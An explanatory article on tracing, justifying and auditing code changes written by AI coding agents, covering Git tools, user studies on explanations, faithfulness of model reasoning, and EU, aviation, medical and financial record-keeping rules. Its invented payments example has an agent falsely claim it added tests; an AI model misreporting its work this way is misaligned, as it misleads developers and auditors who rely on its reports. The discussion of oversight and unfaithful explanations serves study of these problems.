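# Explainability of AI-generated code: can a model's code changes be traced, justified and audited?

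## What does it mean to trace, justify and audit a code change written by AI?

The explainability of AI-generated code is the extent to which people can find out where the code came from, why it is written as it is and whether they should rely on it. It is part of explainable AI, a research field that developed around models that make predictions or support decisions. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) applied the field's questions to models that write code. They define an explanation broadly, as anything that helps people understand the AI well enough to reach their goals, including facts about its training data, performance and limits.

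Tracing, justifying and auditing AI-written code matters more now that models write much of the code that companies ship, at least at the companies that build the models. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and it sells the tool it is measuring. The 80% covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude, but the company acknowledges in a footnote that "our attribution pipeline has gaps". Anthropic therefore cannot determine who or what wrote every line in its own codebase. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge,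 so a model both writes and reviews many of the changes.

### The vocabulary of a code change

Many software projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files. A commit is one stored snapshot of the project, with an author, a date and a pointer to the commit or commits before it. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states rather than changes, so a developer sees a change by comparing two snapshots. The line-by-line comparison is called a diff.

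Developers usually work on a branch, a separate line of development, and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request includes a written description, the commits, the results of automated checks such as tests, and the diff, which reviewers can comment on line by line.

The usual tool for tracing a line of code is `git blame`, which shows the commit that last modified each line of a file, with the author's name and the date. Git's manual warns that the output doesn't cover deleted or replaced lines. More importantly here, the output doesn't connect a line to the failure that prompted the change, as *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) points out. A reader can look up the commit's message, but the author may not have written the reason there.

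A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The software around the model, often called the harness, carries out these actions. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes the loop. The harness sends the model a prompt with instructions and a list of available tools, and the model replies with text. If the text contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to run some function, the harness extracts and runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the conversation each time.

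A session is one continuous conversation between a developer and a coding agent, including everything the agent did in it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The action log is the list of tool calls in that file. Two other kinds of text from the same session are easy to confuse with the log. The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes before or between its actions. The self-report is the agent's own description of its work, such as a closing summary or a pull request description. The harness records the action log, but the model writes the chain of thought and the self-report, so either can mention a test that the model never wrote.

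### An invented example: the payments fix

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that it sometimes charges their cards twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to stop the duplicate charges. The agent makes 22 tool calls. It edits lines 41 to 70 of `payments/retry.py`, which controls how many times the shop's software resends a failed payment request. It cuts the retry limit from 5 to 3 and runs the existing tests. It then reports, "Reduced retries from 5 to 3, added tests, all tests pass," although it changed no test files.

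The diff confirms the new limit. The action log contains the test run and its output, so a reader can check whether the tests passed. The tests described as added do not exist. The summary also does not cover whether the change prevents duplicate charges, which is what the developer asked for. A duplicate charge can occur when the bank takes the money but its confirmation gets lost, so the program tries again. This can still happen with a limit of 3, only fewer times in a row.

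### Three questions about one change

Tracing a change means finding out where it came from. A year later, the developer's colleague might run `git blame -L 41,70 payments/retry.py` to check the thirty lines in question. If the developer committed the work under her own name, the colleague sees her name and a date, but no sign of an agent. The change's full origin, or provenance, is the person, tool, model, prompt and session that produced it. Attribution is narrower and means assigning particular lines to the person or model that wrote them. Traceability is the ability to follow links between related items, here from the customers' complaint to the prompt, then to line 41, and then to a test.

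Justifying a change means giving reasons to accept it. Provenance does not help much with this, because the team could know the exact model and prompt and still have a program that charges people twice. Evidence about the code would help, such as a test that simulates a lost confirmation and counts the charges. That test would be just as useful if nobody knew who had written the retry function.

A code change can be audited if an outsider can check its trace and its justification without taking the word of the developer or the agent. Someone who receives only the pull request can disprove a false claim that tests were added, because the diff lists every file that changed. But the diff doesn't show how many times the agent ran the tests, or whether it tried another fix and gave up on it. The session file would record that, but it is stored in plain text on the developer's machine, where she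 can edit or delete it, so it may be of little use to an auditor even if it serves the developer well.

Researchers distinguish these terms in different ways. Alssadi and colleagues use auditability to cover regulated industries' need to certify both the provenance of every line and the test evidence that justifies it. They use traceability for the information that an agent generates while it writes, tests and repairs code, which current agents discard when they finish. This grouping suits a system that stores a line's origin and the related test failure together. It is less suited to judging ordinary projects, where a team often has decent evidence for either the origin of the code or its justification, but none for the other.

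### The code, the model and the course of the work

"Explain this change" is an ambiguous request, because it may concern any of three things.

An explanation of a code change may concern what the code does, for example that the new version of `retry.py` gives up after three retries instead of five. Anyone who can read the language can establish this by reading or running the code, including a programmer who didn't write it or a different model without access to the session that produced the change.

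The question may be why the model produced the code. This includes what in the prompt, the files the agent had read or the model's training led to a 3, and why the agent lowered a limit instead of making the program check whether a charge had already gone through. These questions are about causes inside a system that nobody can read directly.

The question may instead be about how the agent did the work, including which files it opened and in what order, what it ran, and what the results were. The action log records this to the extent that the log is complete.

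People often confuse the three. Sun and colleagues held nine workshops with 43 participants and sorted the participants' questions about code-writing models. They separate "how" questions, about the way a model works in general, from "why" questions about one particular output, which were usually prompted by a surprising or suspicious result. One participant asked, "Why did the AI think that its code satisfied the requirement?" That could be a request for evidence that the code does satisfy the requirement or for the cause of the model's output, and answering one would not answer the other. None of the study's eleven categories covers the steps a model takes as it works, probably because of the study's date. The participants looked at tools that translated or completed a piece of code in one go, so there were hardly any steps to ask about, unlike with an agent that makes 22 tool calls.

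Maintainers often don't know why code was written the way it was. Code survives for years, but the reasons behind it are lost unless somebody records them, a gap some writers call intent debt. A maintainer without those reasons may be tempted to ask the model for them.

### Post-hoc and faithful explanation

A post-hoc explanation of a choice is one given after the choice is made. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output. These properties are independent, so an explanation can have both or neither.

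Suppose the developer asks the agent after the edit why it chose 3. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the question added at the end, and the model generates an answer, for example that three attempts are a common convention and balance lost sales against duplicate charges. But the number may have come from a constant in another file that the agent opened earlier in the session, or from the many retry functions in the training data that contain a 3. The edit would be the same in each case, and the model could give the same fluent explanation.

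*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers not to confuse plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model decided. The paper gives the example of a system in which an extra component explains a model's decisions. The component is trained to produce text that resembles sample explanations, and nothing guarantees that this text matches the model's decision process. A coding agent is somewhat different, since the same model makes the edit and explains it. But it has learned from many texts in which programmers give good reasons for retry limits, so it can give such a reason whether or not that reason influenced the edit.

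Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, however closely they read it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Improved performance among people who see the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users get better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. By the same reasoning, a company whose reviewers catch more bugs when they see the agent's explanation next to the diff has learned that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

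Experiments can provide some evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. In the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg survey, researchers remove the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. For the retry limit, one could delete the constant from the other file, run the agent again several times and see whether it still settles on 3. An appeal to common convention is harder to test because the input contains nothing to remove. Erasure also assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse. They doubt that any method will prove faithful in every case, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input.

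A chain of thought does not necessarily avoid this problem, even though the model writes it before the edit. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a model is said to be interpretable by design, that claim needs testing like any other. The same applies to written reasoning, and only experiments can show how far it reflects the real causes of the edit.

The claim "added tests" is easy to check because it describes an action, and a reviewer can see from the diff within a minute that it is false. Reviewers can check statements about actions against a record that the model did not compose, but they mostly can't check statements about reasons this way. Accurate statements about actions therefore give a reviewer little basis for trusting the model's statements about reasons, though the reviewer may be tempted to trust them.

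An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among people's reasons for explaining things, and notes that an explanation may convince whether or not the model's output was correct. This can mislead a hurried reviewer, but it also means that the argument can be examined separately from its origin. If the developer finds in the shop's payment records that requests that fail after three retries almost never succeed on the fourth, she has a reason to accept the limit of 3, whatever led the model to it. She would still not know where the number came from, and customers might still pay twice.

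## What do developers, reviewers and auditors need explained?

A developer asked for the payments fix, a colleague reviews it, someone else maintains `retry.py` a year later, and an auditor may examine it after a customer complains. Each needs something different explained. Researchers have mostly studied developers and reviewers, and they know more about what people ask for than about what helps them find mistakes.

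### What programmers asked in 2022

Sun and colleagues ran one of the first systematic studies of the subject through workshops with participants from a large international technology company. Each workshop covered one of three uses of a model: translating code into another programming language, completing code, or writing code from a request in plain English. Participants looked at real model output, imagined being a software engineer whose team had just received the tool, and wrote down the questions they would have. They then grouped the questions and voted for the most important.

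The researchers sorted the questions into eleven categories. About 16% concerned input, meaning what the model can work from, for example "How specific does the input need to be to get a good output?" The next most common categories were:

- output, such as whether the model would also generate tests
- how the model works in general
- performance, such as how correct a translation was guaranteed to be
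- how to get a better result, such as more efficient code

Questions about why the model produced a particular output came seventh, behind questions about controlling things like the choice of packages. The remaining categories were training data, system requirements, limitations, and what would happen if the input were different. Participants mostly wanted to know how to use the tool well. The setting encouraged this, since the tool was new to them and none of them had to approve or maintain the code.

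Sun and colleagues also showed participants mock-ups of four features. The first was documentation of the model's purpose, performance and training data. Participants wanted it to cover the generated code too, including its correctness, efficiency and licence. The second put a wavy underline beneath lines for which the model had low confidence. Participants liked being directed to weak spots, but also wanted to know why confidence was low and what the alternatives were. The third highlighted the parts of the input to which the model had given most weight when producing a selected piece of code. Participants thought this would help them reword their requests.

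The fourth feature, social transparency, would let team members see how their colleagues used the model. Some participants asked for something closer to provenance. They wanted to know at every stage of development whether the AI, a colleague or another source had written a piece of code, partly so they would know who was accountable for it.

These reactions show which features programmers liked, but not whether those features work. The code in the translation workshops contained a subtle bug, but the facilitator pointed it out, so the workshops didn't test whether an underline or a highlight would have helped participants find it.

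### From suggested lines to whole changes

A developer can deal with a suggested line of code quickly. *An Eye for AI* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 35 professional and student developers as they programmed with a code-suggestion tool. They never looked at about half of the suggestions, and they spent an average of about 0.9 seconds on each of the others. They used fewer than a quarter of the suggestions they looked at. A bad suggestion briefly interrupts the developer, who can ignore it and keep typing.

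Nobody can judge the payments fix in 0.9 seconds. Before the developer sees it, the agent has decided which file to edit, what to change and which tests to run. The 2022 questions about input still apply because she has to word the request, but she now also needs to know what the agent did, what it checked and what it left out.

She may have made some of these choices herself, in conversation with the agent. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical exchange. The developer states a goal and some constraints, the agent proposes a plan, the two refine it over several prompts, and the developer tells the agent to apply it. She then commits the code, but the reasoning stays in her conversation history, where her teammates can't see it. Saving the last prompt would not help much if it was "go ahead", because a teammate would need the earlier messages in which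 the developer and the agent settled on the plan.

Developers also begin overseeing agents before there is any code to review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly at work and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the first prompt, planning the work with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Developers need different information for each. When planning, they need to know how the agent has understood the request, and when reviewing, they need to know what it changed and how it tested the change.

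### Reading the agent's reasoning

Some coding agents display their chain of thought as a separate message, which looks like a ready-made explanation. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) asked 36 software engineers (26 from a technology company and 10 from a university) about these messages, then interviewed four of them. Each participant read one sample conversation with Cline, an open-source coding agent, in its planning mode, which lets it read and search files but not edit them or run commands.

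The engineers valued the messages for showing the reasoning behind an answer, helping them spot errors and increasing their trust in the agent. The questionnaire listed all three reasons, so the engineers might not have named them unprompted.

The participants' complaints, in their own words, are more informative. Many found the messages too long, and some found them repetitive or full of unfamiliar technical terms. One participant, who worked on the systems that build and run software, expected different reasoning from someone in his field, so he told the agent to explain itself as a specialist would. Others felt that the agent was "talking to itself". Some, including one who said the reasoning had "nothing to do with me", thought of it as a way for the model to reach a better answer and saw no need to read it.

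Engineers went back to the reasoning when the output was wrong. One participant said the messages got in his way when the code was correct but became important when it contained errors. Reading the reasoning only after noticing a problem saves time when the error is obvious, such as a crash, but it will rarely help engineers discover a problem. For example, the payments fix passes the existing tests and lowers the limit as described, so the developer has no obvious reason to open the reasoning, even if it shows the agent considering a check for an existing charge and dropping the idea.

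Catalan and colleagues propose showing a short summary first, with details on demand, and linking each piece of reasoning to the code that resulted from it. These links would make a long message easier to use, but they would also imply that the reasoning caused the code, which may not be true. The researchers expect their findings to hold when an agent edits files and runs commands, but they didn't test this.

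### Reviewing code with an AI label

A reviewer often has less information than the developer. She sees the diff, the description and perhaps a label marking some of the code as AI-generated. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how such a label affects reviewers by asking 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. In two of the files, comments attributed one or two passages to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the date and the prompt.

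Humans had written all of the code. The researchers took it from pre-October 2021 versions of two open-source projects and planted some faults in it. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in code quality could not explain differences in how people read it.

An eye tracker measured how long participants fixed their eyes on each passage and how far their eyes jumped between fixations. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. The label made participants look for longer, mainly at the more complex code. It added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, on a 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. The length of the jumps hardly changed on any passage, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more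 thoroughly.

Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether participants found the planted faults, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Its cause is also unclear. The label always came with a prompt, so participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt rather than checking it more carefully because they distrusted AI. An experiment that varied the label and the prompt separately could settle this.

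Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement, and their eyes moved back and forth between the prompt and the code as they checked one against the other. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it before the code to learn what the code was for, and two used it both ways.

In the payments fix, the agent was prompted to stop duplicate charges. A reviewer who treats the prompt as a requirement will look for the lines that stop them, find only a lower retry limit, and ask the developer about it. If she treats it as documentation, she may assume that the code stops duplicate charges and miss the problem. Showing reviewers the prompt is probably worthwhile, but they should know that it records what someone asked for, not what the code does.

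Reviewers also differed in what they looked for. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other twelve changed their criteria according to how much they trusted AI: those who trusted it more focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked for errors in logic. The double charge is an error in logic, so the more trusting reviewers might well miss it.

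### Checking without reading everything

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correctness. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites the same interviews as evidence that developers rely on summaries and spot checks instead of reading the full action log. It also cites a study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output.

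The samples are small, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees were also experienced programmers and heavy users of agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which seems right.

Spot checks are reasonable when there is so much material. Most of the agent's 22 tool calls might be uninteresting file reads, and a developer who studied all of them would lose much of the time the agent had saved her. The danger is checking something that has little to do with the problem. The shop's existing tests pass whether the limit is 5 or 3, because none of them simulates a lost confirmation. They are good evidence that the change hasn't broken anything they cover, but they don't test for the fault customers complained about.

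The evidence so far on whether better displays make an agent's work easier to check is discouraging. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in three user studies that people had difficulty verifying an agent's work from a basic log of its actions. When the researchers then gave participants an interface designed to help them find errors, it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In code review, a reviewer who feels surer without being much more accurate may approve a bad change more readily.

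It is also a reason to be careful with studies that ask people whether an explanation helped. *Useful but Unwieldy* relies on such answers, and so does the evaluation of Tracybot, a tool that links lines of code to the conversation behind them. In a survey by Albu and colleagues, 21 of 24 participants gave the tool's way of grouping prompts at least 4 out of 6 for how clearly it represented the developer's intent. But they were judging screenshots and had not used the tool. A stronger test would give reviewers changes with known faults, show the explanations to only half of the reviewers, and count the faults each group found and the bad changes each group approved.

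### What each role needs to know

The developer needs to know what to do next. If customers are still paying twice, she has to find out whether to reword the request, edit the code herself or send the agent back to look for another cause. An explanation of why the model chose 3 would help her only if it pointed to something she could change, such as a misleading constant in another file.

The reviewer has to decide whether to merge the change, so she needs to know what the developer asked for and whether the code does it.

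The maintainer comes to the code later, perhaps because the shop has changed banks and somebody wants to raise the retry limit. An AI label would be of little use to him because it would show where the 3 came from but not whether anything depends on it. The saved conversation might show that, but only if the developer and the agent discussed the number. Tracybot can turn a conversation into a decision record, but the developer still has to write the reasons for the decision and its consequences.

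An auditor asks who approved the change and on what evidence. Sun, Khojah, Catalan, Dhanorkar and their colleagues all recruited people who build software, not people who audit it, so auditors' needs have to be inferred from the job and from legal duties. Khojah and colleagues found participants torn over whether the original developer or the reviewer is responsible for verifying AI-written code. They add that company policies call for careful checking without defining it. If the developer and the reviewer each leave the checking to the other, the pull request will still contain a named, dated approval, so an auditor also needs to know what the approver checked.

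The auditor's needs can also conflict with the developer's interests. A complete log of the payments session would show how the developer spent her afternoon, and some participants in the Tracybot survey warned that companies could misuse such records to monitor developers.

The table applies the four roles to the payments fix.

| Role | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What has to change so that customers stop paying twice? | A test that simulates a lost confirmation and counts the charges; the action log, to see what the agent has already tried |
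| Reviewer | Is this change fit to merge? | The original request beside the diff; the result of the lost-confirmation test on the new code |
| Maintainer | Why is the retry limit 3, and is it safe to raise it? | A note written at the time with the reason for 3 and the options rejected; payment records that show how often a fourth retry succeeds |
| Auditor | Who approved the change, and on what evidence? | The approver's name, the exact version approved and the test results the approver saw, in a record that nobody could alter without detection |

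## What do laws and industry standards require?

Record-keeping rules for software mostly depend on what a program does and who supplies it, not on who wrote it. The payments fix could fall under several sets of rules or almost none, depending on whether the shop sells its software, handles card details itself or is listed on a stock exchange. Few of these rules mention AI-written code, although people often claim that the EU's AI Act requires logs of it.

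### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems in fields listed in the act's Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers. Annex III covers software that ranks job applicants but not software that resends card payments. Suppose the developer moves to a company that sells an applicant-ranking program, and a coding agent writes most of its code.

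The European Commission publishes the act article by article. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. According to Annex IV, this documentation must cover:

- how the provider developed the system, including any third-party tools it used, where relevant
- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
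- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- relevant changes over the system's life

A maintainer would find much of this information useful, especially the rationale. The provider has to record it whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A coding agent probably counts as a third-party tool, so a provider that used one may have to describe how. But a paragraph stating that developers used an agent and reviewed its output might be enough. Annex IV doesn't require a list of the lines the agent wrote, or the prompts used to generate them.

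The claim about logs usually rests on Article 12, under which high-risk systems must allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs have to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. These purposes all concern a system in use, which suggests that "lifetime" does not include development. For remote biometric identification, the article sets a minimum: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. By analogy, the applicant-ranking program's log might show when it ranked a group of applicants, but not who wrote the ranking function.

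The mention of substantial modifications is the best support for the claim. The definition reproduced in a September 2026 copy of *Article 12* covers changes after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. An agent's later edit to the ranking function could be one. Even then, the logs would have to help people notice the modification, and this requirement would be the same whether a person or a model had made it.

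Some engineers read the article more broadly. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the act, connects it with tracking training experiments and data versions, so that a provider can trace bad behaviour back to the data behind it. This is sensible practice, but it goes beyond the article's wording and doesn't cover the authorship of source code.

Annex III doesn't list software development, so an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system. If it were, the claim would be right, because the agent's operation would consist of writing code and a log of that operation would record its edits.

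Article 13 requires providers to explain the finished system to deployers, the organisations that use it. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how to interpret its output and logs. An employer, for example, would learn what an applicant's score means but nothing about how the system's code was written.

None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

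### Does AI-written code need a mark?

Article 50 of the act has applied since 2 August 2026, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Its second paragraph requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Code is text in the ordinary sense, and Article 50 doesn't exempt it from the marking duty, but guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exclude source code, including comments that form an integral part of it. The Commission repeats the exclusion in its questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. According to the guidelines, the duty exists to protect people from deception, so it doesn't extend to content that people are not meant to interpret or act on. This reasoning fits code awkwardly,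 since reviewers do interpret code and act on it. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree, but for now providers have little reason to mark code.

The guidelines also exclude an agent's chain of thought because it is an intermediate step. Providers do not have to keep a full history of the content's origin and later changes, even for content they must mark.

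The agent's self-report, such as a pull request description, is harder to classify. It is prose written for people to read, so it looks more like the text that providers must mark, unless an exception for business use or product development applies. The agent's summary of the payments fix could therefore need a mark even though the thirty lines of code it describes do not.

Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The guidelines apply this requirement to coding agents but not to code completion. They also exempt coding assistants available only to professional developers, who are very unlikely to mistake them for a person.

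This duty matters more when an agent deals with people who didn't start the session. For example, if it opens a pull request in another organisation's open-source project and answers the maintainers' questions, under the guidelines it should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The maintainers would then know part of the change's provenance. But the duty concerns the conversation, and nobody has to copy the information into the commit, so it may be missing when someone runs `git blame` a year later.

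### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) affects far more ordinary software. It sets security rules for "products with digital elements", roughly the hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. The Act probably doesn't cover the shop's own website, because the shop runs the software but doesn't supply it to anyone. A company that sold `retry.py` as part of a payments plug-in would have to comply, whether a person or an agent wrote the file.

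Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will need technical documentation that covers the product's design and development, its cybersecurity risks, its test results and how they handle vulnerabilities. They must keep this documentation for at least ten years. They must also test and review the product's security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay.

The documentation must include a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the outside packages the product uses directly. It therefore records where packages came from, but not where individual lines of code did. If an agent adds a new payments library to the plug-in, the library must be listed. If the agent writes the retry function itself, or reproduces forty lines of somebody else's library from its training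 data, the list need not change.

The duty to report security problems has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. It covers vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents. The duplicate charge is a costly bug, but nobody would have to report it under this act unless it also involved one of these. The Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives these deadlines:

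| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware of it | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware of it | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

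Under the regulation, manufacturers' reports must describe the problem, its severity and the remedies, and for an incident the likely root cause. The text, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), doesn't require provenance data or set a 48-hour deadline. ITPro's *Developers are slacking on AI-generated code safety* wrongly states that organisations must provide a detailed assessment, including provenance data, within 48 hours of becoming aware of a breach. Good provenance records could still help a manufacturer find the affected products within 24 hours.

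### Requirement, code and test in safety-critical software

Standards for safety-critical software go further and require links between what the software should do, the code and the tests. Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough to certify. Medical device makers use IEC 62304, and carmakers and their suppliers use ISO 26262. All three are stricter where a failure could do more harm.

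DO-178C requires the most detailed chain of links. Engineers break system requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements precise enough to code from. For more critical software, they must link each low-level requirement to the source code that implements it. They also link requirements to tests and tests to results. The links must work in both directions, so a reviewer can find the code that implements a requirement or the requirement that explains a piece of code.

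For the payments fix, the chain might begin with a requirement that the shop charge a customer no more than once per order. A low-level requirement could then be that the program check whether a charge has gone through before it retries. A reviewer would look for that check in lines 41 to 70 and not find it. Working back from the code, she would also ask which requirement the limit of 3 served. Under DO-178C, the company would have to justify or remove any code that served no requirement.

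The standard also requires engineers to measure how much of the code their requirement-based tests exercise. At the most critical level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests never reach some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Measuring this would help catch code that an agent added without being asked.

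IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to link a situation that endangers patients to the software fault that could cause it, to the measure that controls the risk and to the evidence that the measure works. They must also be able to trace a change to the request and approval behind it. ISO 26262 requires carmakers to link each safety requirement to the higher-level requirement it came from, to the parts of the design that implement it and to the tests that check it.

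These links give an outsider evidence for accepting the code without an explanation of why a model wrote it. But this works only if the requirements come from somewhere other than the code. An agent could write the retry function, then a requirement that the program make no more than three retries, then a test that checks for that limit. The chain would be complete and the test would pass, but the function would still charge customers twice.

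### Could a coding agent qualify as a tool?

Under DO-178C, a company that wants to rely on a tool's output without verifying it in the usual way must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it does a stated job reliably. A companion standard, DO-330, sets five levels of rigour for qualification. An agent that wrote code for the most critical aircraft software would need the strictest level, because its mistakes could end up in the aircraft.

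To qualify a tool, the company has to define what the tool should do and then test it against that definition. This is feasible for a program that turns diagrams into code by fixed rules, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a language model that accepts almost any request in plain English and may answer the same prompt differently each time.

A company can avoid the problem by verifying the agent's code as thoroughly as it would a programmer's. The company still saves time on writing the code but no time on checking it, and checking accounts for much of the cost of aviation software.

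The car standard uses a different method with a similar result. A carmaker rates a tool on whether its errors could affect safety and how likely later steps are to catch them. If those steps are very likely to catch the errors, the tool doesn't need qualification. IEC 62304 has no qualification scheme of its own, but ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical device makers, requires them to validate software they use in their quality systems.

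Regulators have published less about AI-written code than about AI inside products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's work on machine learning and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled devices mainly concern models that run in an aircraft system or a medical device. Little of that guidance applies to an ordinary program that a model wrote but plays no part in running. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports that no standard framework exists for applying software quality assurance to agent-written code. It notes that existing practices assume that people write the code and that someone independent verifies it.

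### Change control in finance and company audits

Financial auditors examine software changes because a faulty or dishonest change can distort a company's accounts. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor examines those controls too. The act doesn't mention code review. Companies comply with the act partly through change control, a procedure for requesting, testing, approving and releasing changes.

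An auditor typically takes a sample of the year's changes and asks for records showing that each one was requested, tested, and approved by an authorised person before release. The auditor also checks that nobody could both write and release a change alone. An approval given in conversation is of little use, because the auditor needs a record with a name, a date and a link to the change.

The payments fix might also come under PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. Version 4 requires a company to document each change to its live systems, including the reason, the security impact and the approval. The company must also test that the change doesn't weaken security. If people review the shop's own code by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, and management must approve the code before release.

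The payments fix could meet all these requirements and still leave customers paying twice.

### When one agent writes and another reviews

Separating the author from the approver makes fraud harder and gives a company another chance to catch mistakes. Coding agents can defeat both purposes while the records still look correct. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account and the developer who prompted it approves the change, software that compares account names will find two accounts, but only one person has taken part. A company can prevent this by treating whoever prompted the agent as the author.

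If another agent approves the change, there may be no human check. One developer could control both agents, so this does little to prevent fraud. It may also miss mistakes. Bhave and colleagues warn that when similar models write the code and the tests, they may fail in the same way. A reviewing agent might share the first agent's assumption that fewer retries solve the problem.

Most of the rules were written for human reviewers, so they don't clearly settle whether a model can review code. PCI DSS allows automated code review, but its rule about manual review refers to individuals other than the author. DO-178C allows a tool to do the work of an independent human verifier, which again raises the problem of qualifying a language model. The quality plan that Bhave and colleagues follow for nuclear software is clearer. It requires an independent human reviewer, and Bhave and colleagues don't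 accept an agent as a substitute.

A company can still have an agent review every change before a person does. But for a change to pass an audit, the company should name a human approver who didn't prompt the agent that wrote the change or the agent that reviewed it, and keep the evidence the approver saw.

### Duties and recommendations

Recommendations come closer than most laws to describing the records that a maintainer or auditor of AI-written code would want. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for AI in government, agencies "must" make their AI systems auditable from end to end. This "may include" a record of who modified a system, under what authority and why, but that particular record is not required. The standard applies to AI systems, not to ordinary programs that AI helped to write.

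The table sorts the rules by whether they depend on AI having written the code. Each rule covers only certain products or organisations.

| Status | Source | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Duty whoever wrote the code | AI Act, Articles 11 to 13 (high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Design rationale, signed test reports, logs of the system in use, instructions for deployers |
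| Duty whoever wrote the code | Cyber Resilience Act (mostly from December 2027) | Technical documentation, a component list, vulnerability reports |
| Duty whoever wrote the code, where a regulator or customer requires the standard | DO-178C, IEC 62304, ISO 26262 | Links between requirements or risks, the software and tests |
| Duty whoever wrote the code | Financial controls; PCI DSS by contract | Evidence of testing and approval, usually by someone other than the author |
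| Duty because an AI system is involved | AI Act, Article 50 | Notice to people dealing with an agent, unless this is obvious; no mark on source code |
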